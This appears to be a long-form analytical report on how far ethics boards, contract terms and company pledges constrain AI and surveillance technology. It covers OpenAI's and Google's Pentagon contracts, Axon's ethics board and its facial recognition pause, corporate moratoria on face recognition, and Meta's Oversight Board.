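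OpenAI announced new wording on 2 March, three days after Altman's original announcement. Altman said the company had been trying to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI industry, but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives a milder reason, that the company wanted to make its principles as clear as possible.

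The new text forbids the intentional use of OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. It adds that the Pentagon understands this to rule out deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with purchased personal data. This closes the most obvious gap in the first version. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

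The prohibition leaves gaps because it covers only Americans and only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, and the published text does not define surveillance. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card", because an agency could collect Americans' data while pursuing a foreign target. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, doubted that the military would regard compiling dossiers from commercial data as surveillance. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) discloses that Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

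The amendment did not change the wording on weapons, which bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI relies more on the fact that its models run only in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. That argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost its connection, but the restriction to the cloud would not prevent an officer from using a model to help choose targets.

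OpenAI says it can check compliance itself, because it operates the safety filters and has engineers with security clearance working alongside the military. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract. Outsiders can't check any of this, because OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract. Its head of national security policy, Katrina Mulligan, told one critic that she had no obligation to share contract language. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract could settle what it meant. He suggested that either OpenAI knew its red lines were fake or it understood the contract differently from the Pentagon.

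A lawsuit later forced the release of some of the paperwork. In September 2026, Biddle reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* on a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom turn down a military request. OpenAI said that the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. An outsider with the document therefore still could not establish which terms were in force.

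The assurance about intelligence agencies is also narrower than it may appear. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command when it announced the amendment. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract did not contradict the announcement. But Cyber Command and the NSA have shared leaders, including Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board.

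OpenAI amended the contract within days after staff and customers objected. No new council, board or review step produced the amendment. It changed the contract's wording, but nobody outside has shown that it changed what the military does with the model.

### Google's classified contract

In January 2026, Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop software for controlling drone swarms by voice. It withdrew on 11 February, although its submission had been among the successful ones. Records seen by Bloomberg indicate that it withdrew after an internal ethics review (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026). Google officially attributed the withdrawal to a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson said that it wanted to concentrate on work where its models were most effective.

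If the records are accurate, an ethics review stopped a weapons-related project a year after Google had deleted its ban on weapons. Companies usually exaggerate the influence of their ethics processes, but Google understated it here. It may not have wanted to raise ethical objections with the Pentagon, which was threatening Anthropic at the time. Other companies carried on, as they had with Maven. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that two companies in the contest would use OpenAI's technology, though only to turn commanders' speech into digital instructions.

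On 27 April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. More than 560 employees had published a letter that day asking Pichai to refuse, as The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported. The known terms compare poorly with OpenAI's:

| | OpenAI, as amended in March 2026 | Google, as reported in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
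| Domestic surveillance | "Shall not be intentionally used" to surveil US persons | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control where law or policy requires a human | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps full control | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

In a contract, "should not" expresses a wish, whereas "shall not" is binding. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports experts' view that Google's wording put no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said that Google would have to remove a technical safeguard if it interfered with a lawful action the government wanted to take. Bullock also warned that unseen clauses might weaken OpenAI's assurances,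 because OpenAI had published less of its contract than was known of Google's.

Google told reporters that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Wang (2026) reports in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work") that Google later told the BBC it reviewed all such contracts through a consistent process that included its AI principles. By Google's account, then, its review process approved this contract, ten weeks after the drone contest seems to have failed a Google review.

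Turner offers a good explanation of how both could happen. Reviewers can see what a specific product like a drone swarm is for, but they can't tell from a contract for any lawful purpose what the customer will do, and on a classified network they may never find out. That leaves them unable to weigh the benefits of a use against its harms. The old exclusions would also have been somewhat hard to apply, since Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone. But opponents of the deal could have quoted them as a published promise, and Google would have found it awkward to promise never to deploy AI in weapons while giving up any veto over deployment.

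Turner had tried to fix this before the deal. He wrote a 25-page proposal for a seven-member review body that would advise the chief scientist and Pichai on contracts. Google's cloud business would have had two of the seats, and the body could have delayed a deal by no more than ten days. A yearly report to all AI staff would have disclosed any case in which executives overruled it. Hassabis asked senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, and Turner never received an evaluation. This account comes from a disappointed participant, but the proposal was modest, and Google signed the deal without adopting it.

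Staff had less power than in 2018, for reasons that had little to do with the Principles. Layoffs had made jobs less secure. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since closed many of the internal mailing lists that employees once used to organise. Competitors had also accepted similar terms, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, as EconoTimes reported in *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Pentagon had shown with Anthropic what it might do to a company that refused. Google now risked being shut out of government business altogether if it refused, rather than losing a contract as in 2018.

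The Maven protest did have one lasting effect. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026 because it had dropped a contract in 2018 and might do so again. Google had dropped that contract under pressure from its employees, which suggests that the protest did more than the written principles to persuade the officials that the company might refuse work.

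The departures continued through the year. In June, a Google director left over the Pentagon contracts (Collins, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). In August, Hassabis stepped aside as head of Google DeepMind after what Axios called a groundswell of employee pushback and the loss of several leading researchers (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Some company sources partly blamed low morale for a months-long delay to a new Gemini model. If they are right, the backlash delayed a non-military product without stopping the military contract.

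In October two more researchers at Google DeepMind, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, resigned over the military work. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto how the Pentagon used its AI, and little knowledge of how it was deployed. Liguori spoke out despite contract terms that she said would have barred her from criticising Google for life. Breese reported in November that her case had helped force Google to reverse its policy of gagging former staff. Google had announced no change to the Pentagon contract.

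## Did an ethics board and company moratoria keep face recognition from the police?

An ethics board can judge a body camera that matches faces more easily than a cloud contract that allows any lawful use, because the camera's purpose is obvious. Axon, the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States, kept face recognition off its cameras for almost six and a half years after its ethics board advised against it. The board deserves some credit, but the technology also worked badly and several cities were banning it. Axon returned to face recognition with a trial in Canada in December 2025, long after most of the board had resigned over another product. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited their own sales of face recognition in 2020, but police could still buy it from specialist suppliers.

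### The board and its first critics

Axon, which also makes the Taser, announced its AI Ethics Board on 26 April 2018. Axon (2018) said the board would give expert guidance on AI products, with particular attention to their effect on communities. No single scandal had forced the company to create the board, but cameras were getting cheaper and Axon was turning to software for revenue. NPR's *Body camera maker weighs adding facial recognition technology* (2018) explained that real-time face recognition could help Axon sell subscriptions to police forces.

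More than 40 civil rights, technology and privacy groups wrote to the board on the day it first met, as Segarra (2018) reported in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology*. They wanted it to declare live face recognition on body cameras unethical whatever the safeguards. They also argued that an ethics process was not legitimate unless people from heavily policed neighbourhoods had a central role in it. This backlash came after Axon set up the board, though Axon may have set it up because it expected a backlash.

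The criticism did affect who joined. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited to the board declined, partly because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The board then grew from eight members to eleven, with at least one member from an affected community.

The board could only advise, but Axon had promised in writing to discuss ethically risky products with it before launching them. Members could question engineers and speak publicly about a product once Axon had released it. They reported in 2019 that Axon had never refused them information, which few of the in-house reviewers in the interview studies could have said. There were lapses, and in one case the board learned of a product only shortly before the meeting where it was meant to discuss it.

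### The 2019 recommendation

The board spent more time on face recognition than on anything else in its first year. It considered three uses that it expected to be less controversial: identifying drivers who had forgotten their licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. Each was more complicated than it looked. For example, most open warrants in the US are for minor offences, so a camera set to flag everyone with a warrant would mostly flag people who posed little danger.

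In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It explained that a claim of 99% accuracy meant little without details of the lighting, the distance and whether the camera was moving. The software also made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. The board would reconsider only when the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across such groups. It also wanted evidence that a product would bring real benefits, and thought no jurisdiction should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process.

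The board asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching products, either for body cameras or for Axon Evidence, the online system where police store their footage. Axon agreed only that it would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", as quoted by EFF, a digital rights group. This did not mention Axon Evidence, and it left the company free to do research. In the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*, Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University and a board member, still praised Axon for acting consistently with the board's concerns.

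Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, later wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025) that the company had kept working on face recognition in the laboratory throughout the pause. Some of this work may have followed the ethics board's advice, because the board had asked Axon to invest in fairer training data.

### How much of the pause was the board's doing?

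Axon consulted the board early and had a commercial reason to ignore the advice. Smith says police agencies wanted the feature, and he told Quartz in May 2019 that rivals such as Motorola already sold face recognition to the police.

Axon had other reasons to wait. By the board's own account, nobody at the company was then working on putting face matching into a product, and a camera's battery could not have supported continuous scanning for a whole shift. Quartz's *Axon, the maker of police body cams, won't pursue facial recognition* quotes Smith as saying "We have paused" in May, a month before the board's report. The board may still have influenced the pause, since Smith had been attending its meetings for a year.

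Governments were also restricting face recognition. San Francisco banned its city agencies from using it in May 2019, and Oakland and Somerville were close to doing the same. In October California banned it on police body cameras for three years, starting in January 2020. Even if Axon had rejected the board's advice, it could not have sold the feature to police in the most populous state during that time. But the ban lapsed at the start of 2023, and Axon waited almost three more years.

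Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, did not have Axon's board, so it is a rough guide to what might have happened without the board. In 2025 Motorola told the Associated Press that it could add face recognition to body cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively. Perhaps poor accuracy and public opposition were enough to deter any large supplier, or perhaps Axon's refusal made it embarrassing for a competitor to go first.

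The board's most likely contribution was to turn Axon's hesitation into a public promise, with published reasons that critics could quote if the company changed its mind. That probably lengthened the pause but is very unlikely to account for all of it, especially since the board was not there to enforce it for the last three and a half years.

The board may have had a clearer effect on a less famous product, an existing software tool that collected data from social media. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members credited their influence with Axon's withdrawal of the tool. But they did not explain how Axon reached the decision, and they had an interest in showing that their years on the board had achieved something.

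### The Taser drone

Axon also asked the board about arming a drone with a Taser. The board considered the idea for more than a year, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. In spring 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a limited pilot program, in which police would have used the drone only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. Members knew Axon could go ahead anyway, so they specified the controls a responsible program would need and started writing a public report.

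Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, on 2 June, Smith announced a much larger plan to install Taser drones in schools and other public places and activate them through AI-powered surveillance. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings, and for years it had warned Axon against constant real-time surveillance. Friedman told The Markup that he had begged Smith not to announce the plan before consulting the board, as Axon's operating principles required.

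Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June. Some accounts say the board had eleven members, but twelve had voted on the pilot. The nine wrote that they had always known they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but had now lost faith in the company as a responsible partner. Axon halted the Taser drone project the same day. Smith said the announcement had been meant to "initiate a conversation", according to The Star's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as nine on ethics board resign*.

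The board's vote did not restrain Axon, but the resignations and the bad press that came with them stopped the drone project within four days of its announcement. Members can resign only once, though, and those who used this strongest form of pressure against the drone also gave up their say over face recognition.

The halt did not last. In April 2023 Axon said it saw opportunities for robots carrying "less-lethal" payloads, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and small ground vehicles. Some of Sky-Hero's machines carry a device meant to disorient people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. A charitable foundation that held Axon shares proposed that the company drop the Taser drone. Axon opposed the proposal, estimating that police could have used such a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it had examined. Axon did not share the analysis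 when The Markup asked about it.

As of September 2023, Axon had no Taser drone for sale and said it was still exploring the concept. In 2024 it expanded its drone business in another direction by buying Dedrone, which makes drone-detection equipment, and according to Axon (2026), the US Department of Homeland Security chose its system to monitor airspace and identify drones. The resignations therefore delayed the armed drone and may have made Axon more careful about where it proposes to use one, but Axon never renounced the idea.

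### The replacement council

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. The company calls it independent, although, unlike the old board, it was led by an Axon executive vice-president. The council reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. The old board hadn't examined every product either, but it chose its own priorities and gave Axon unsolicited advice.

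The new council came closer to meeting one of the demands from 2018. Axon has listed 15 members in the United States and Britain, including people who have been in prison and a mother whose son was shot dead. They know far more about being policed than most technologists do. But Axon's descriptions mention no computer scientist, and the old board had relied on computer science expertise to question Axon's engineers about error rates.

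The council has also been harder for outsiders to assess than the old board. In 2023 The Markup could find no public reports or operating principles from it, and Axon declined to make its members available for interview. Axon had also removed the old board's reports from its website. It later offered a year-end report from the council. The foundation that had opposed the Taser drone complained that Smith had not committed to following the council's advice. Because the council can only advise, the lack of published recommendations left it with less power than the old board had.

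### The Edmonton trial

On 2 December 2025 Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of body cameras that compare faces with a watch list. About 50 officers wore them, in daylight only, and the trial was due to end that month. The Associated Press reported that the main list held 6,341 people whom police had flagged for reasons such as violence, weapons or risk of escape. Another 724 people had at least one warrant for a serious crime. That is roughly one name for every 150 residents, although some of those listed may live elsewhere. In 2019 the ethics board had discussed a list of only "a small subset of individuals".

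Officers did not find out during the trial whether their cameras had made a match, because trained staff reviewed the results later. The police hoped a future version would warn officers when a dangerous person was nearby. An immediate warning would be more useful but riskier, because an officer who wrongly believes someone is violent may use more force than necessary.

Smith's main reasons for resuming were that the software had become much more accurate, the rules for overseeing it were clearer, and police still wanted it. He also cited an American survey in which 78% of adults thought face recognition could help to find missing people and 74% thought it could help to solve crimes faster. Those figures show that people expect the technology to work, but not that they want every officer to wear it. Smith insisted that the trial was "not a launch", and said that Axon had chosen a place outside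 the United States where the police already had experience with face recognition.

The trial probably did not meet the old board's conditions. Axon said that accuracy had improved, but Friedman said the company needed to disclose its evaluations. Axon also acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, which was one of the board's main reasons for refusing in 2019. A trial might be a sensible way to measure that difference in practice, but the results would need to be published, and the people on the street had not agreed to take part.

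Friedman, who had chaired the board, objected to the process as well as the technology. "A pilot is a great idea", he told the Associated Press, but he saw neither transparency nor accountability in this one. He thought elected lawmakers should decide, certainly not vendors. Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding with insights from its new council but did not say whether the council had recommended the trial.

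Local oversight was limited. The Edmonton Police Commission, a civilian body, had reviewed the plan in September and raised no objection because the plan was only for a test. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's assessment of the privacy risks on the day of the announcement. She said the police needed her approval before starting, but they disagreed, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

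In April 2026, CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* (2026) identified the supplier of the software, which Axon had declined to name, as Corsight AI. Police in Essex, England, had temporarily paused their use of Corsight's software after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that the Edmonton trial had lost a week to a "critical fault" and that the police had asked for three more weeks in January. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto, argued that the trial had no legal basis. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), she called it probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had observed in Canada. The chair of the police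 commission disagreed about the law and said that the police would report on the trial before taking further action.

In October 2026 Axon announced the Body 5, a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and 20% more battery life than the previous one. Axon (2026) did not list face recognition among the camera's features. But limited hardware was one reason face matching was impractical in 2019, and the Body 5 reduces that limitation.

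### IBM, Amazon and Microsoft

Three much larger companies announced limits on face recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. None of the announcements came from a new ethics board. The companies were responding to the protests and to years of criticism from civil liberties groups and researchers, whose audits had found that commercial face-analysis software made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. The three promises sounded alike, but they covered different things:

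| | What the company stopped | For how long | What it still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Selling general-purpose face recognition and analysis software to anyone | No end date | Systems built for a particular purpose |
| Amazon | Police use of face recognition in its Rekognition service | One year, then extended in 2021 until further notice | Use by groups looking for missing children and trafficking victims |
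| Microsoft | Selling face recognition to US police departments | Until the US has a national law "grounded in human rights" | Sales to police in other countries |

IBM's promise was the broadest, since it covered every customer, but it cost the company little because face recognition had never been a large part of its business. IBM had also promised to give up only "general-purpose" face recognition, and in 2023 it took on a £54.7 million contract to build a biometric system for the British government that would let police and immigration officers match photographs of faces. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose and could not process video. That is a fair reading of the wording, though it would have surprised many people who welcomed the announcement in 2020.

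Amazon's moratorium took a tool away from police who were using it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of the best-known users of Rekognition, suspended its face recognition programme after Amazon announced the one-year ban. Amazon had said that a year might give Congress enough time to pass suitable rules. Congress passed none, and Amazon kept the ban when it could have let it lapse, which counts in its favour. But the ban is narrow. Amazon's terms apply it to police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations, and exempt searches for missing people. Rekognition can also find objects in pictures, and in 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project to use Rekognition for tasks such as spotting weapons.

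Microsoft said in 2020 that it was not selling face recognition to US police departments, so its moratorium ended no existing sales. In 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to sell face recognition to a Californian law enforcement agency that wanted it in officers' cars and body cameras, because the software would have wrongly flagged women and minorities too often. Microsoft had published principles for face recognition a few months earlier. The refusal is better evidence of restraint than the moratorium, although the only public account of it is Microsoft's.

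Microsoft made its limit stricter in one respect in 2024, when it changed the terms of Azure OpenAI, a service that gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. The new terms forbid police anywhere in the world from using the service for real-time face recognition on body cameras in uncontrolled surroundings. Edmonton's police hope to use face recognition in almost exactly this way, but they don't need Microsoft's service for it.

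All three limits shared this weakness, because police in the United States could turn to specialists such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia, which had made no such promise and for which face recognition was a core business. A moratorium by a company with many other products can reduce the choice of suppliers and may make the technology less respectable, but it cannot keep face recognition from a determined police force. Axon's refusal probably mattered more, because a force that already used its cameras and storage could not easily add live matching from another company without Axon's help.

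### What six years of delay is worth

A delay can prevent harm even if the company eventually releases the product. Suppose police cameras check a million innocent people a day, and the software wrongly matches one in 1,000 of them to a watch list. Officers would receive 1,000 false alerts a day. If six years of research cut the error rate to one in 20,000, they would receive 50. These numbers are invented, but they show why waiting for better software could spare many people a dangerous encounter with the police. Waiting would also mean losing any good the worse software might have done in the meantime, such as finding a missing child.

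That loss is hard to estimate. Police in London have used live face recognition, mostly from fixed or vehicle-mounted cameras, and the Associated Press reported 1,300 arrests in two years. Some of those people would have been caught anyway, and body cameras move more and capture faces from worse angles. In 2019 the benefits would probably have been small, because the software performed poorly in such conditions.

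The delay also gave lawmakers time to act, but their responses varied. The European Union banned police from scanning faces in public in real time except for serious crimes such as kidnapping and terrorism. Several US states and dozens of cities passed or proposed limits, but California let its ban on face recognition in police body cameras expire. By the end of 2025, the Trump administration was trying to discourage states from regulating AI. In Edmonton, the police and the privacy commissioner disagreed about whether the trial needed her permission.

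Axon had made its pause depend mainly on the state of the technology, so better software gave it a reason to resume whether or not the law was ready. The board had also asked for democratic approval, but Axon never promised to wait for it. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the board members who resigned, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

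## How much does Meta follow its Oversight Board?

Meta promised in advance to carry out its Oversight Board's rulings on individual Facebook, Instagram and Threads posts, whereas Axon could reject anything its ethics board advised. By the Board's account, Meta has kept that promise. Meta can still reject the Board's wider recommendations, which affect far more users. It has followed between 19% and 77% of them, depending on what counts as following. The Board helped bring in labels for AI-made pictures and videos, but Meta surprised the Board by rewriting its content rules in January 2025. The Board also has no authority over Meta's AI assistant.

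### How the Board works

Facebook, now Meta, announced the Board in 2018, the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The company also faced anger over hate speech on its platform during the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, and over posts it had removed under vague rules. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, the Board writes that people inside Facebook accepted that executives should not make such important decisions alone. An outside board could also take some of the blame for unpopular decisions.

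Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back committed money if it dislikes a ruling, but it decides whether to add more. Members serve fixed terms under the Board's own leadership.

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process can appeal to the Board, and Meta can also refer cases. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), the Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, including eight referrals from Meta, and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. It had decided 74 cases in the previous three years. Of the 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when its selection of a case leads Meta to reverse its original decision on a post.

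The Board's rulings decide whether a post stays up, and Meta must carry them out unless doing so could break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and enforcement, sometimes in a policy advisory opinion, which addresses a general question instead of a single post. Meta must reply publicly to each recommendation within 60 days but need not adopt it. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek saw this as the main limit on the Board's power, pointing out in *Facebook's Responses in the Trump Case Are Better Than a Kick* (2021) that Meta can ignore the most consequential parts of the Board's decisions.

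### From 19% to 77%

By the end of 2025 Meta had replied to 326 recommendations, according to Louise Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Meta's own account. The Board sorts its recommendations by what Meta has done about them, and its annual report gives a breakdown as of 18 August 2025. The categories add up to 315 recommendations. Each row below adds another category to the row above it:

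| What counts as following a recommendation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence shows that Meta did all of it | 60 | 19% |
| ... or did part of it | 107 | 34% |
| ... or Meta says it has done it, or already did it, without publishing evidence | 154 | 49% |
| ... or Meta reports progress | 243 | 77% |

Meta declined 46 of the other 72 recommendations, 12 of them after studying their feasibility. It either ignored the remaining 26 or reframed them, answering a different request from the one the Board had made.

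The Board's headline figure of 74% should match the last row of the table but is lower. The Board does not explain the difference, or why it gives the total as 317. Its description of the figure is a larger problem. The Board's five-year review says Meta has "implemented 75%" of the recommendations, and its co-chair Khaled Mansour repeats the claim in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, adding "in full or in part". Published evidence showed full or partial implementation for only 34% of the recommendations. Meta was still working on another 28%.

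The 47 recommendations in the third row are weak evidence of influence, because the Board changed nothing where Meta was already doing what it recommended. A fairer measure of compliance leaves out unfinished work and counts only the 226 recommendations that Meta had either declined or said it had dealt with. There was evidence that Meta had fully or partly implemented 47% of these, up from 41% in December 2023.

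The 2023 figure comes from *Burden of Proof*, a paper by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues on the Board's staff about how they check compliance. In its first year the Board recorded only whether Meta agreed to each recommendation. It then hired a team to ask for proof, such as a new rule on Meta's website, screenshots of a message to users or an internal document. It also began to state in each recommendation what would count as carrying it out.

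Changes to written policies are much easier to prove than changes to the systems that enforce them. Of the recommendations that Shiffman and colleagues could confirm as fully or partly implemented, 51% concerned policy wording and 29% concerned enforcement. Among those still in progress, 47% concerned enforcement. The 34% figure may therefore leave out some real improvements inside Meta, but many of the changes it includes are to policy wording.

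Meta keeps its own tally, in which "complete" means that it has done what it promised in its reply, which can be much less than the Board asked for. For example, the Board wanted Meta to make sure that researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread, could manage with its replacement. The Board's measure of success was that at least 75% of them would say so in a survey. In the appendix to its report on late 2025, Meta listed improvements to the new tool, mentioned no survey and marked the recommendation complete. It also marked complete a request for figures on restricted accounts by region and country, pointing to reports it publishes under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Those reports cover only EU countries, and Meta publishes them in large part because of the law.

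All these figures come from the Board or Meta. Outside experts have mostly assessed individual replies rather than counting them. In 2021 Lawfare, a legal publication, reviewed Facebook's early replies and welcomed the company's acceptance of some of the broader recommendations. But it considered some of the commitments vague and thought others probably described things Facebook was already doing.

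### Labels on AI-made media

In 2023 a Facebook user posted a real video of President Joe Biden, edited so that he appeared to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Meta left it up because its rule on manipulated media covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said. In February 2024 the Board upheld Meta's decision in a binding ruling but called the rule incoherent. It recommended that Meta label altered media and remove it only if it broke some other rule. This recommendation was not binding, but it helped to change the product.

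Meta started labelling AI-made and altered video, audio and images in May 2024. Over 29 days that October, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million pieces of content with AI labels, and Instagram users viewed 330 million. People clicked for more information on 6 million (about 2%) of the Facebook posts and 13 million (about 4%) of the Instagram posts. A label can warn people who never click on it, so these low rates do not mean that the labels failed. But the Board has published no evidence on whether the labels made people less likely to believe fakes.

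Meta would probably have introduced some labels anyway. It was already labelling images made with its own AI generator, and the day after the Biden ruling it announced plans to label images from other companies' tools. Two months later it announced a wider scheme that included video and audio, citing the Board's feedback. The Board's most likely contributions were the wider coverage and Meta's shift from removing altered media to labelling it.

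The labels left Meta with the harder job of spotting dangerous fakes quickly. In March 2026 the Board ruled on a fabricated video of an attack on Israel, posted during the Israel-Iran conflict of June 2025, and made seven recommendations. Meta replied on 8 May, and Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026) lists the answers:

| What the Board asked for | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| A separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
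| Action on dangerous misinformation in a crisis without waiting for outside partners to report it | Already does this |
| Visible details of where a piece of media came from | In part |
| Better tools for detecting AI-made content | In part |
| Watermarks and origin details on everything Meta's AI tools produce | In part |
| Much more frequent use of its "High Risk" labels | Assessing feasibility |
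| Published penalties for users who fail to disclose AI-made content | Assessing feasibility |

Meta accepted none of the seven recommendations in full, yet at least four would improve the Board's headline rate. Mansour doubted that Meta was already doing enough in crises, because its approach relied on predicting false claims before an event. He also complained that Meta had been assessing a few earlier recommendations for more than two years.

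In September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove two more deepfakes, one of a Scottish councillor and one of a Muslim campaigner (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). Meta had decided to leave up the video of the councillor, which contained hate speech against refugees. The Board made nine more recommendations. It called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to prioritize AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). By then Meta had been labelling AI content for more than two years.

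### Special treatment for prominent users

Cross-check is a Meta programme that gives posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users an extra review before Meta removes them. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal revealed that the programme had shielded millions of accounts from normal enforcement. The company then asked the Board for an opinion. In December 2022 the Board found that the extra review took more than five days on average, during which a harmful post could stay up and spread. It concluded that the programme served Meta's business interests more than its human rights commitments, and made 32 recommendations.

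Meta replied in March 2023 and accepted 26 of the board's recommendations in full or in part. It promised regular reports on the programme and new criteria for who would be in it, "to better account for human rights interests and equity", as Roth reported for The Verge. It refused to mark the protected accounts publicly, arguing that this could make them targets. That argument has some force for a dissident or a journalist, but much less for a head of state or a company that advertises on Facebook. Without the marks, users cannot tell whether a post is still up because it follows the rules or because its author's account is protected.

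The Board later wrote that Meta had dealt with bias in cross-check, but did not give the figures an outsider would need to verify this, such as how long harmful posts by protected users now stay up compared with everyone else's.

Even without the Board, the newspaper's revelations would probably have forced some changes to cross-check. But the Board turned a general complaint into 32 specific requests, and Meta had to answer each one in public. The digital rights advocates Jillian York and Dia Kayyali had doubted that this would be enough. In *The Facebook Oversight Board is making good decisions* (2021), they agreed with most of the Board's recommendations but said that in their experience the company was reluctant to make changes that hurt its profits.

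### The January 2025 overhaul

On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the largest change to the company's content rules since the Board began work. In the United States, Meta would stop paying outside fact-checkers and rely on Community Notes, which users write to add context to misleading posts. Zuckerberg said the old approach had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship".

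The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) noted that Meta gave no examples of overreach or data on error rates. Meta also dropped its bans on calling gay people mentally ill and calling women "household objects or property". Its automated systems would no longer look for less severe violations, only for violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud.

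Meta does not seem to have consulted the Board before overhauling its rules. The changes took the Board by surprise, according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*. In April the Board published its first decisions since the overhaul. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, it criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Meta had not said publicly whether it had assessed the effect on human rights beforehand. The new rules did not alter the outcome of any of those cases, so the Board could respond to the overhaul only with recommendations, and it made 17.

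In some of its recommendations, the Board asked Meta to study how the new rules might harm LGBT people and people outside the West, to reduce the risks, and to report to the Board every six months. In another, it asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy on hateful conduct. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing whether all of these were feasible. Engadget's headline presented the reply about "transgenderism" as a refusal. Almost a year later, Meta still listed the recommendations as under assessment. If it had agreed to report every six months, the first report would have been due by then. The Board has no power to set a deadline for Meta's decision.

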